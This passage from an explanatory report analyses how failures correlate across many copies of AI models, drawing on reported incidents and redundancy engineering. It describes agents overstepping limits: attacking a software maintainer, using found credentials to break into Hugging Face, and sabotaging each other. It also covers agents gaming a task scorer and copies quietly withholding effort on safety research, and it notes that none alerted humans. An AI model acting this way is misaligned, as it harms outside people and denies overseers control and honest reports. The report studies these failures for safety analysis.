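Scatter within a context does not prevent many copies from failing together. By this measure, the failures under the rare disposition are 99% incoherent, yet they come about 100 at a time. In an experiment in the same paper, the researchers averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini on each science question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change. Totals over thousands of copies behave like very large averages, so the noise mostly cancels and what all the copies share remains.

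Some of the measured variance also comes from differences in context, because the runs on the multiple-choice questions received different worked examples at random. Hägele and colleagues warn that bias could dominate where training rewards the wrong thing, though they do not think this happened to any meaningful extent in their tasks.

In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) accepts the measurements but rejects the policy conclusions. Kinne argues that high variance is not the same as incoherence, and that the method works only where someone already knows the right answer. Kinne worries most about a model whose outputs stay consistent while drifting away from reality, and founded a company that offers a way to detect such drift. The objection to the word "incoherence" is mostly about definitions, but the one about known answers is harder to dismiss. Consistent drift would count as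 bias if anyone had the right answers to compare it with, but open-ended work, where harmful choices are most likely to matter, rarely has known answers.

Better evidence on harmful choices comes from a security exercise that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running in July 2026 to test several models with internet access. According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, AISI found unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s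 incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that case in a simulation. Just before submitting the code, the model had a summary of earlier work to go on. The researchers added between 0 and 16 clarifications to this summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and ran 25 copies at each of nine levels of clarification. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs even with 16 clarifications, although about four were enough for most copies to say, when asked directly, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

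A true rate of 89%, or log-odds of about 2, would still produce 25 out of 25 one time in 20, so the result does not establish certainty. But it is far above the 21% for the whole exercise, and the mechanism described above is a likely explanation. Under that explanation, chance and circumstances early in a run affected whether a copy attacked the maintainer at all, and the model's disposition led the copies that did to continue. The 25 copies made the same choice even though their contexts differed. The researchers chose the clarifications at random at the lower levels and let the simulated exercise unfold separately in each run. However, every replay began with earlier steps against the maintainer already taken, which probably made it easier to carry on.

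The other models behaved differently in the same situation. Across all ten models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested this way, 42% of runs continued the attack, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The pooled figure is little help in predicting what copies of Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5 will do.

The institute also built 100 new simulated scenarios and ran most models several times on each. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its 500 runs. If it always tried in 60 scenarios and never in the other 40, two runs of the same scenario would always agree. If it instead had a 60% chance of trying in every scenario, two runs would agree only 52% of the time. The first case is probably closer to the truth, because the reasons the model gave for holding back were mostly practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an email account, and these are often part of the scenario and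 so the same in every run.

### When a choice follows the stakes

A model can respond directly to the stakes of a choice, because its context includes a description of the situation. Multiplying the average probability of failure by the average harm is therefore another shortcut that goes wrong, since the probability of failure may vary with the harm. The stakes can affect a pump bearing only indirectly, for example if the most important pumps carry heavier loads and wear out sooner.

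Let p be the probability of failure in a task and H the harm that a failure there would do. Expected harm per task is the average of p × H, and

average of (p × H) = (average p) × (average H) + Cov(p, H)

The covariance, Cov(p, H), is positive when failures are more likely in tasks where they do more harm. As an invented example, suppose 99% of tasks are routine, with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and a loss of $100 per failure. The other 1% are critical, with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and a loss of $1 million per failure.

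- Average p is about 2 in 100,000 and average H is $10,099, so their product is about $0.20 per task.
- The true expected harm is about $10.00 per task, almost all of it from the critical tasks.
- The covariance makes up the missing $9.80.

The shortcut is too low by a factor of 50. If the model is more careful when more is at stake, the shortcut is too high. Swapping the two failure rates, for example, makes the product about $10.00 and the true figure about $0.20. The direction of the error therefore depends on how the model's care changes with the stakes, which can't be determined from an overall failure rate.

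The evidence on direction is mixed. Järviniemi and colleagues found that when Opus 5 held back, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which is the careful pattern. They take Mythos 5's mentions of practical obstacles to suggest that it would attack more often where attacking is easier. Attacking may well be easier where the stakes are high, because people give trusted systems both wide permissions and important work.

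A more calculating model might save its misbehavior for the best opportunities. Anthropic tested this by telling Mythos Preview to attempt secret side tasks only when confident of avoiding detection. On one set of tasks, the model attempted a single task and succeeded undetected about 35% of the time, much better than usual. On another set, the same instruction lowered its success rate. Anthropic interpreted these results to mean that the model could not reliably identify good opportunities in April 2026. The tests did not closely match the situations that worry Anthropic most, and abilities have advanced since then.

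A rule such as "act only when the gain is large and nobody is checking" leads every copy in the same position to make the same choice. If an emergency puts thousands of copies in that position at once, the number of failures and the harm from each can rise together.

### Aligned or misaligned together

In 2020, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger made a broader version of this argument, expecting advanced AI systems to be aligned together (really trying to do what their developers intend) or misaligned together. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so a developer will run many copies of one system instead of training many. Other developers will tend to copy whatever method worked first. On this view, the alignment of the first very capable system matters enormously, because later ones will probably share its flaws and people will have fewer chances to learn from small failures.

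One objection is that companies train models further for different jobs, which could change their alignment. Hubinger answered that for a sufficiently general system, this extra training mostly determines which task it does, without changing what it is trying to achieve. A second objection is that developers who discover a flaw will try to fix it, so using the same methods today doesn't mean future models will share the same flaws.

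Recent results fit the claim about copies better than the claim about different systems. In the institute's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, while its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Opus 5 in 1%, though all three come from the same developer. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that the newer models more often suspected their alignment was being tested, so part of the improvement may come from behaving well when observed. But even a disposition to behave well only when observed would differ from Mythos 5's, and all copies of the newer model would share it.

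Copies of a model can be misaligned together across most of their behavior or only on certain inputs. Anthropic's April 2026 report calls these coherent and context-dependent misalignment, and treats them as ends of a spectrum. A coherently misaligned model is well described as one consistent agent with bad aims that influence most of what it does, even when its behavior looks fine. A model with context-dependent misalignment is safe except on the inputs that bring out a misaligned pattern. As a rough measure of coherence, the report proposes the fraction of all possible inputs on which researchers would find misaligned computation if they could see perfectly what goes on inside the model.

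Anthropic considers coherent misalignment more severe than misalignment with a narrow trigger. If more inputs set it off, they are more likely to include the best opportunities for harm, and many small harmful actions can add up. Coherent misalignment would also have been active during training and survived it, which makes it more likely to be covert. However, testers can find it more easily, whereas a narrow trigger may never appear in a test.

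The proposed measure is less suited to estimating how many copies will fail in a given week. It counts possible inputs, but copies actually receive only a tiny, changing selection of them. A phrase that appears in one possible input out of a billion could be in half of all contexts on the day a popular website prints it. The report makes a similar point, that context-dependent misalignment could still produce many small harmful actions if the same triggers were reliably present in many similar contexts. An estimate of total harm depends on the share of real traffic that contains a trigger, and above all on how high that share can go in a single day.

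## How contact between copies spreads a choice

Copies can also produce triggers for one another. When they share a notebook, message board or folder of files, what one copy writes becomes part of another's context and can change what that copy does. The calculations so far rely on this never happening. When it does happen, failures remain correlated even for a fixed shared failure rate θ, so the number of failures no longer follows the binomial formula.

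### Failing alike and following others

Suppose three copies of a model delete a company's backups on the same afternoon. They may all have received the same confusing instruction and reacted in the same way. Or one copy may have deleted some backups first and written in a shared log that this was a quick way to free up space, and the other two may have read the log and followed its example. If the first copy had crashed that morning, the other two would still have deleted backups in the first case, but probably not in the second.

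A list of failures may not show whether copies influenced each other or shared a common cause, as a classic example from the mathematician George Pólya shows. Suppose copies act in turn. In one version, they never communicate but share an unknown failure rate θ, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In the other, there is no shared rate, but each copy sees what the earlier ones did. After k failures among n copies, the next fails with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), so the first copy fails with probability 1/2 and, if it does, the second fails with probability 2/3. The chance that the first two copies both fail is 1/3 in either version, since the average of θ² is 1/3 and 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Both versions give the same probability to every possible sequence of outcomes, so nobody can tell them apart from the outcomes alone, however many copies act.

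To tell whether the copies share a failure rate or follow one another, an experimenter could hide the earlier copies' actions from the later ones. This would make their failures independent if they had been following one another, but would change nothing if they share a rate. Outside an experiment, the best evidence is what each copy had read before it acted and what reasons it gave.

Contact between copies probably doesn't explain the repeated mistakes in the Anthropic incidents described earlier, because each incident involved a single copy of Claude and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents. Contact is harder to rule out in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across runs, and used accounts that other agents had created.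 The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs, but these may not have been nine separate decisions.

### A simple model of spread

Suppose each failing copy leads R others to fail, on average, and each of those leads R more. One starting failure then produces an expected total of

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

as long as R is below 1. At R = 0.5 the total is 2, the original failure plus one more on average. At 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100.

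When R is above 1, the sum has no limit. Each round of failures tends to be larger than the last until few unaffected copies remain. Let z be the share of all copies that fail in such an outbreak. If failing copies influence others at random, an average copy receives R × z influences strong enough to make it fail, and the chance that it receives none is e^(−Rz). The share of copies that escape is also 1 − z, so

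1 − z = e^(−Rz)

An outbreak is not certain, because the first failing copy may influence no others. In this version of the model, the chance that one failure sets off a large outbreak is also z. The table shows this for 10,000 copies.

| R | Chance that one failure starts a large outbreak | Total failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | practically none | 2 on average |
| 0.9 | practically none | 10 on average |
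| 1.5 | 58% | about 5,800 in an outbreak |
| 3 | 94% | about 9,400 in an outbreak |

Suppose again that each of the 10,000 copies has a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing without prompting from the others. The chance of at least one failure stays at 9.5% whatever R is, because some copy has to fail first. But the expected number of failures rises from 0.1 to 0.2 if R is 0.5, and to about 330 if R is 1.5. In the latter case, there is a 5.7% chance of an outbreak that reaches most of the copies. Testing one copy at a time would give the same 1 in 100,000 in every case, because it misses failures that other copies cause. The chance of any failure is still at most N × p, but when contact is possible, the true p includes those failures.

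R, the average number of copies that directly follow one failing copy, depends on the copies' surroundings as well as the model. If 10 other copies see what a failing copy did and each has a 5% chance of following, R is 0.5. If an operator connects more copies to the same message board, so that 40 see it, R rises to 2, although each copy's chance of following is still 5%.

As with p, an analyst who is unsure of R should average the results over its possible values. If R is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the expected total is about 5.6 failures per starting failure, whereas using the average R of 0.5 gives 2.

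### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence on contact comes from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reconstructed the events over six days at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

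On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Each had a task from ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The ExploitGym paper estimates that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs.

At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help on a message board that other agents could see. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files.

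Most of the discussion was about cheating. The agents wanted a general way to trick the program that scored their tasks, and some hoped that data on Hugging Face would show how the scoring worked. On 10 July one of them found working login credentials for the site and posted them. Early the next morning the same agent made a breakthrough in accessing the company's systems, and another agent reproduced it and reported this on the board.

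At that point about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. Within hours, over 90% of the 533 agents active there during this period were taking part. In all, about 700 agents joined the attack. About 95% of them were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended them, so the drop in activity is not evidence that the spread was ending on its own.

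### Three joining rates

The share of agents that joined the attack depends heavily on which agents an analyst counts. If "tens of thousands" means 20,000 to 100,000, the 700 attackers were between 0.7% and 3.5% of all the agents OpenAI launched. They were 58% of the 1,200 agents that used the board. Among the 533 agents active there in the main period, over 90% joined. For a new batch of 50,000 copies, the lowest of these rates would mean 350 attackers and the highest more than 45,000.

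Most copies never found the board and so never faced the choice, which means the low rate doesn't measure how likely a copy was to accept or refuse. No agents would have joined a collective attack if OpenAI had succeeded in keeping them apart, and probably far more than 700 would have joined if it had shown the board to all of them.

The high rate, by contrast, may overstate how often copies would act on such a message, because agents mostly found the board while looking for ways to cheat. Anderson points out that they were already behaving somewhat badly, and so may have been unusually receptive to an invitation to do worse. A copy making good progress on a solvable task might have ignored the same message.

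Neither rate was stable. The weights did not change on the morning of 11 July, but the attack had started to work, and the agents could read about it. A figure of 20% from the evening before would have been accurate at the time but a very poor basis for planning the next day.

Sol's copies may also have been less likely to join the attack than the research model's. OpenAI searched its records for agents that had used the board and gave the investigators 1,196 transcripts, 122 of them from Sol. If Sol supplied 5% of the 700 attackers, about 35 of its copies joined, or 29% of those on the board, compared with about 62% for the research model. The figures are based on rounded numbers, and Sol's copies may have been active at different times, so the gap is only suggestive.

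The model with a constant R fits these events poorly. It describes a chain in which each copy influences a few others, but one post on a message board can reach hundreds of copies at once. The board also gained readers whenever OpenAI launched another set of agents, as it did on 10 and 11 July. The announcement of the breakthrough was more like the San Francisco power cut, a shared trigger that reached many copies in the same few hours, although the announcement came from a copy.

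### Disposition, trigger and contact

The copies' shared disposition is clearest where they made the same choice without copying one another. OpenAI says its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they were using them again in late June. On 6 July the company switched to a fresh system, which erased the messages. Two days later, agents had set up two new boards, a few hours apart. The second became the main one, and its founder did not know about the first.

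On 9 July an agent on the board created a personal mailbox for replies, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent created its own, which Wijk and colleagues believe was a separate invention. After another eight hours, an agent looked at someone else's mailbox and deliberately copied the idea, and the convention spread. So the habit first arose from a disposition the agents shared and then passed between them by contact.

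The agents also had similar reasons for attacking. The investigators examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classified 97 as wanting access to the scoring program or information about it. Another common reason, which 89 of them gave, was to find solutions or records of earlier attempts at the tasks. An agent could have several reasons, and for about 60% the main one was the scoring program.

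Impossible tasks gave many agents the same problem at the same time, which led them to look for ways around it. Many also shared a mistaken belief. Agents that had read the paper describing ExploitGym concluded that a second check would disqualify anyone who obtained the hidden data in the wrong way, but OpenAI had not included that check. The copies repeated this false conclusion to one another, and much of their research into cheating was an attempt to get past the nonexistent check.

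A choice can spread between copies through orders and appeals. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to it. Some agents became recruiters, looking for others that were running out of time and pressing them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. One agent had promised to take part but tried to delay. It went ahead after a recruiter told it that its own task was lost anyway and that the result could save hundreds of others.

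But only 25 of the 100 agents in the busiest hour joined because of a direct assignment or a division of labor, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Most seem to have joined without orders once they knew an attack was under way. One agent admitted that the attack was outside its task, then justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". It gave both a trigger, the impossible task, and the example of other copies as reasons, and separating their effects would take an experiment.

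Few agents held back. The investigators describe one that recognized the activity as malicious and did not take part, and another that limited what it did but continued. Across all the transcripts, they found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may have made the agents more likely to treat a message from another copy as an instruction.

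The same investigation can't show how much the board mattered. Its transcripts came from searches for agents that had used the board or shown signs of intrusion, about 1,300 in all, so there was no comparison group of similar agents that never found the board. The investigators also couldn't run the research model, so they couldn't restart a copy without the messages to see whether it still attacked. Anthropic did a similar test with Mythos 5, restarting it with altered instructions.

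The stated reasons are weaker evidence than the counts. Wijk and colleagues had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. These copies made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. The investigators also did not have time to check the classification of the 100 agents closely.

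The records of who used the board seem more complete. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages and estimated that agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Agents had tampered with parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though every case the investigators found was a small test.

### When a refusal spreads

One copy can also give another a reason to stop. On the Hugging Face board, one agent had the chance to email a researcher and ask for access to a private dataset. It first asked the other agents for permission. One objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access, and the first agent dropped the idea.

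*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, describes a more consequential refusal from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Several copies of Claude shared a notebook during a safety experiment in which they had to find training data that looks harmless to monitoring systems but makes a model misaligned. One copy accepted that this was legitimate research but was uneasy about producing data that evades monitoring. It decided to stop looking for new methods and only improve existing ones, and it wrote this decision in the notebook.

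Later copies read the entry and did the same. Automated scores still looked normal, and it took three days for someone to wonder why progress was slow and read the notebook. Unlike a conversation, a notebook can influence copies that start long after the copy that wrote in it has finished. Each new copy that reads the entry adds to R, so R keeps growing as long as the entry stays there.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz defends part of what Claude did, because research into new ways to make models misaligned could easily be misused. He asks whether Anthropic really wants a model that agrees to such work without hesitation. He mostly faults the process, since a model that is going to refuse should be free to say so openly. Anthropic was more worried that its models had held back effort on safety research without anyone noticing, and that the behavior had passed from one copy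 to the next.

The spreading model applies equally to a harmful act, a sensible scruple and a mistake, so whoever calculates the total harm has to decide which of them counts as a failure. The published accounts also don't show whether the later copies needed the notebook to hold back. They had the same disposition and the same uncomfortable task as the first copy, so some might have done so without it.

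### Copies in conflict

Copies with the same weights can have conflicting goals. In an Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes, several copies of Claude worked in a shared codebase, with some instructed to convert it to one programming language and others to another. The copies tried to stop one another and shut one another down, and sometimes resorted to sabotage with self-replicating malware.

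Each of these copies pursued its assigned goal too aggressively and treated the others as obstacles. If "failure" means sabotaging another agent's work, they all failed, and the pairwise correlation between their failures could be high without any cooperation. The conflict limited what either side could achieve, but it probably harmed the codebase's owner more than one overeager copy working alone would have.

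Even the agents that attacked Hugging Face together got in one another's way. They invented rules for reserving shared equipment and vetoing risky steps, but did not always follow them. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another found that someone had overwritten work it had asked the others to leave alone.

Copies can also damage other work on shared machines even when they are not in conflict with each other. Anthropic's Risk Report describes an incident in which an employee gave an unmonitored agent an open-ended task that involved starting new agents on a sensitive computer cluster. The agent deleted many other jobs there. Mowshowitz thinks this was an accident, but Anthropic lacked the logs to determine what the agent intended.

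### Experiments on spread

Few tests so far have deliberately put copies in contact, and they measure different things. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt and a shared forum, and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and review one another's work. Anderson reports that such a group finds about as many flaws as agents working separately when both process the same amount of text.

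Anderson argues that a real attack gains more from cooperation, because many agents can act before the defenders respond and one agent may discover what another needs. The Hugging Face attack supports this. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a very long run. In such a case, contact increases both the number of copies that fail and the harm that a given number of failing copies does, so an analyst can't estimate the harm curve from copies that worked alone.

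In 2024, Lee and Tiwari studied how malicious, self-perpetuating instructions spread from agent to agent, a process close to the chain that R describes. In 2026, Papadopoulos and colleagues studied the spread of misaligned ideas and behavior more generally and found the risks easy to reduce for now. Anderson, who reports this result, suspects it may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would arise and catch on in a large group of agents.

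If the result holds outside the laboratory, an imperfect countermeasure can still prevent an outbreak. Suppose R is 2 and a filter removes 60% of the messages that would make another copy fail. R falls to 0.8, and one starting failure leads to an expected total of 5 failures instead of a likely outbreak among thousands. In general, the filter has to remove more than a fraction 1 − 1/R of these messages.

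Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) studied influence that spreads through subliminal associations, which are links not apparent in the text itself. Anderson considers this kind of spread much harder to filter or monitor. A filter that catches 60% of openly harmful messages might catch almost none of the messages that carry these associations, and R would stay near 2.

Even a perfect filter on messages between copies would not stop a shared trigger. Anderson notes that the trigger could also be in a company codebase where many copies work.

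## Whether copies or different models can back each other up

An operator can guard against one copy failing by having a second copy check its work or stand ready to take over. Engineers call this redundancy, and they have models for how much protection it loses when failures share a cause. These models apply fairly well to ordinary mistakes by AI copies, and they show that copies are poor backups for one another. Different AI models are better backups, though less so than one might hope.

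### The beta factor

Suppose a safety system has two identical pumps, either of which can do the job alone, and each fails with probability q when needed. The beta-factor model splits those failures in two. A share β (beta) comes from causes that strike every pump at once, such as contaminated oil, and the rest strike each pump separately. The chance that both pumps fail is then approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

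The table uses invented values, with q = 0.001 and β = 0.1.

| Number of pumps | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 1 trillion | about 1 in 10,000 |

The second pump cuts the risk tenfold instead of a thousandfold, and the third reduces it by less than 1%. Adding more pumps can't take the risk below βq, which here is 1 in 10,000. To get lower, the engineer has to make the pumps more reliable or find a backup that shares fewer causes of failure. Such a backup can be much less reliable than another identical pump and still reduce the risk more. One that fails 5% of the time, but never for the same reason as the main pump, brings the joint risk down to 1 in 20,000.

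The same reasoning applies when developers stack several safety methods on one AI system. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten methods that each fail 1 time in 10, where harm occurs only if all ten fail. The chance of harm is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 1 in 10 if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the methods add nothing. Even a β of 0.1 would make the chance about 1 in 100. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods and tentatively concluded that many of their weaknesses overlap. They argue that researchers should often favor a method that fails differently from the others over a more reliable one that fails in the same way.

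In a common-shock model, components can fail separately, but one event can also make many of them fail at once. The beta-factor model is the simplest kind. Other versions have several kinds of shock, each affecting only the components that share a particular dependency. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies such a model to AI systems that audit other AI systems. An auditor may share a model, training data, tools or safety filters with the system it audits, and each shared item has its own chance of making both miss the same fault.

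Suppose AI reviewers check a program for faults. A defect in their common software tool hides 2% of faults from all of them. Of the rest, each model misses 5% because of a blind spot in its weights, which all its copies share. Each reviewer also overlooks 10% of the remaining faults by chance. One reviewer then misses about 16% of faults. Two copies of one model both miss 7.8%, and at least 6.9% get through however many copies the operator adds. Two different models with independent blind spots of the same size both miss only 4.1%, so they do better than any number of copies of either one.

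A shock may disable only some of what it reaches. Under the rare disposition described earlier, a shared flaw made each copy fail 1% of the time. An analyst who measured how often pairs of those copies fail together would calculate a β of 0.01. The beta-factor model would then imply a 1-in-10-million chance that all 10,000 copies fail together, and almost no chance of 100 or more failing together any other way. The true chance of 100 or more failures was 5 in 10,000, or 5,000 times higher. The beta factor was designed for a few redundant parts, and it can be badly wrong for thousands of copies.

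### Identical software

When every unit runs the same program, β can be 1 for a programming mistake. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. It had two units for measuring its motion, one as a backup for the other. Both ran the same software, which engineers had reused from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and a number related to that speed became too large for the 16 bits of memory reserved for it. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second later.

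The official inquiry connected the shutdowns to the Ariane program's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. If a fault is random, it makes sense for a unit to switch itself off, because the other unit is probably still working. But both units had the same software error, in a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off, so the rule switched off both.

*Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) guides the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff when they review digital control systems for reactors. It lists identical software in a system's redundant channels among the conditions that can make the system vulnerable to common-cause failure. A hidden defect can survive all the usual testing and then appear in every channel when the plant reaches an unusual state.

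The agency does not ask for a β in such cases. In its view, traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are, but engineers can work out what would happen if one occurred. A company that wants to install a digital system has to assume that the shared software has failed and show that it can reasonably prevent or limit the damage, or that the failure matters little to the plant's overall risk. Otherwise, it has to provide a different kind of backup that is unlikely to fail for the same reason. The control room also needs separate displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, unless the company proposes something comparably safe.

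A company can use testing to rule out a shared failure only if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the program's logic. That may be feasible for a very simple device. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows more than 10^1,400 possible 300-word messages, so tests of a language model could not come close to covering every input.

A company can also build the channels differently from one another. The channels must then not share power supplies, memory or communications whose failure could disable the safety function, or maintenance tools that could damage them all. Two AI models from different developers would not meet this requirement if both relied on the same search tool and it returned false results. The NRC also cautions that an existing method for scoring a system's diversity has not been benchmarked, and that companies should not rely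 on it alone.

The guidance also covers systems that act when they shouldn't. A safety system that only partly starts while its display shows success may be worse than one that does nothing, because operators take longer to notice the fault. An AI copy that does a task badly but reports success creates the same problem, and a second copy that accepts the report makes it worse.

### Separately written programs

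Identical programs can fail together, so N-version programming uses different ones. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method's inventors hoped that the programs would fail independently.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working without contact, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 test cases before it ran on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

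Eckhardt and Lee had an explanation that needs no contact between programmers and no shared code. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program written by a randomly chosen programmer fails on input x. Two separately written programs both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

average of θ² = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average failure probability. Multiplying the two averages gives only p², so it is too low unless every input is equally hard. The algebra is the same as for copies that share an unknown failure rate, but here θ varies from one input to the next.

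Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, a tenth of programs fail on each hard input, and no program fails on the rest. The average failure probability is 0.001, and two programs fail together 1 time in 10,000, the same figures as for the two pumps. A third pump hardly helped, because a lethal shock disables every pump. But a third program would reduce the risk to 1 in 100,000, because each new program has some chance of getting a hard input right. The risk levels off only if there are some inputs on which every program fails.

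Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, extends the formula to a pair whose members find different things hard, such as a model that writes code and another that checks it. If θ_A and θ_B are their chances of failing on a given input, the chance that both fail is

p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive when the same inputs tend to be hard for both programs, but it can also be negative. Littlewood and Miller showed that deliberately using different methods can, in principle, make two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, if one program fails only on very large numbers and the other only on negative numbers near zero, they never fail together.

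For two copies of one AI model, θ_A and θ_B are the same, and they are often close to zero or one, as with the hazard codes described earlier. If every value were exactly zero or one, a second copy given the same input would add no protection. Different models help to the extent that they tend to fail on different inputs, and researchers can measure this.

### The experiment repeated with AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the missile specification to 23 models in five coding systems, including Claude Code and Codex. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case screening test. They then ran those 48 on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, and the worst failed on 10,469 inputs.

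At least two programs failed on 429 of the same inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. Most of these joint failures came from one mistake. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in most of the coding systems, but in none of the 11 Codex programs that passed the screening.

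Using different programming languages often didn't prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Some other failures occurred because the specification described an angle ambiguously, and the two readings could give different results when rounding mattered. A backup can't catch that kind of error if it relies on the same reading.

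Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures dropped from 387 to 131, and the highest from 10,469 to 419. These counts are consistent with about 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. A random group of three includes at least two of those 18 about 31% of the time, and 31% of 419 is about 130, close to the average of 131. Voting almost eliminated the mistakes that only one program made, but when two of the three shared the circle mistake, they outvoted the correct program.

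The experiment covers a single specification, with one program for each combination of system, model and language, so it can't show how much copies of one model differ on the same job. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared such copies in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt and five attempts for each combination. They discarded attempts that failed a few basic tests and calculated what majority voting would achieve with the rest.

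Their main measure compares the improvement from voting with the improvement that independence would have given:

share of gain realized = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability if independent − average reliability of its members)

A value of 1 means that voting helps as much as it would with independent programs, and 0 means that it doesn't help.

| Where the programs came from | Three programs | Five programs |
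|---|---|---|
| The same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At least two different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Mixing models raised the benefit considerably, but to less than half of what independence would give. Mixing languages helped less, and mixing prompts hardly helped at all, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. Giving each copy of a model a different job description is therefore unlikely to give each one a different set of blind spots.

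The calculation for independence assumes that all tests are equally hard, so some of the shortfall arises because some tests are harder than others, not because of anything special about AI. Eckhardt and Lee would have expected the same effect with human programmers. The difference between 0.27 and 0.44 is better evidence about sharing a model, because both figures use the same baseline. The gap in how closely failures matched was also wider on unusual inputs, such as numbers at the limit of the allowed range, and unusual situations are when a backup is needed most.

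Mixing models of different quality can lower the success rate. The strongest model, GPT-OSS, solved 98% of its retained attempts alone, and its best pairing with another model reached 97%. Nogueira and colleagues recommend testing the best single model before using a mixture. Their tests left out the largest models then available and used contest problems, which have clearer instructions than most work. They expect messier tasks to produce more correlated failures.

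Different models also make similar judgments. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families gave about as much information as two independent votes. The evidence conflicts on whether this overlap will shrink as models improve. The stronger models in the contest study had more distinctive failures, but Ghanem cites work by Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors are becoming more alike as capability increases.

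### Two agents on the same mission

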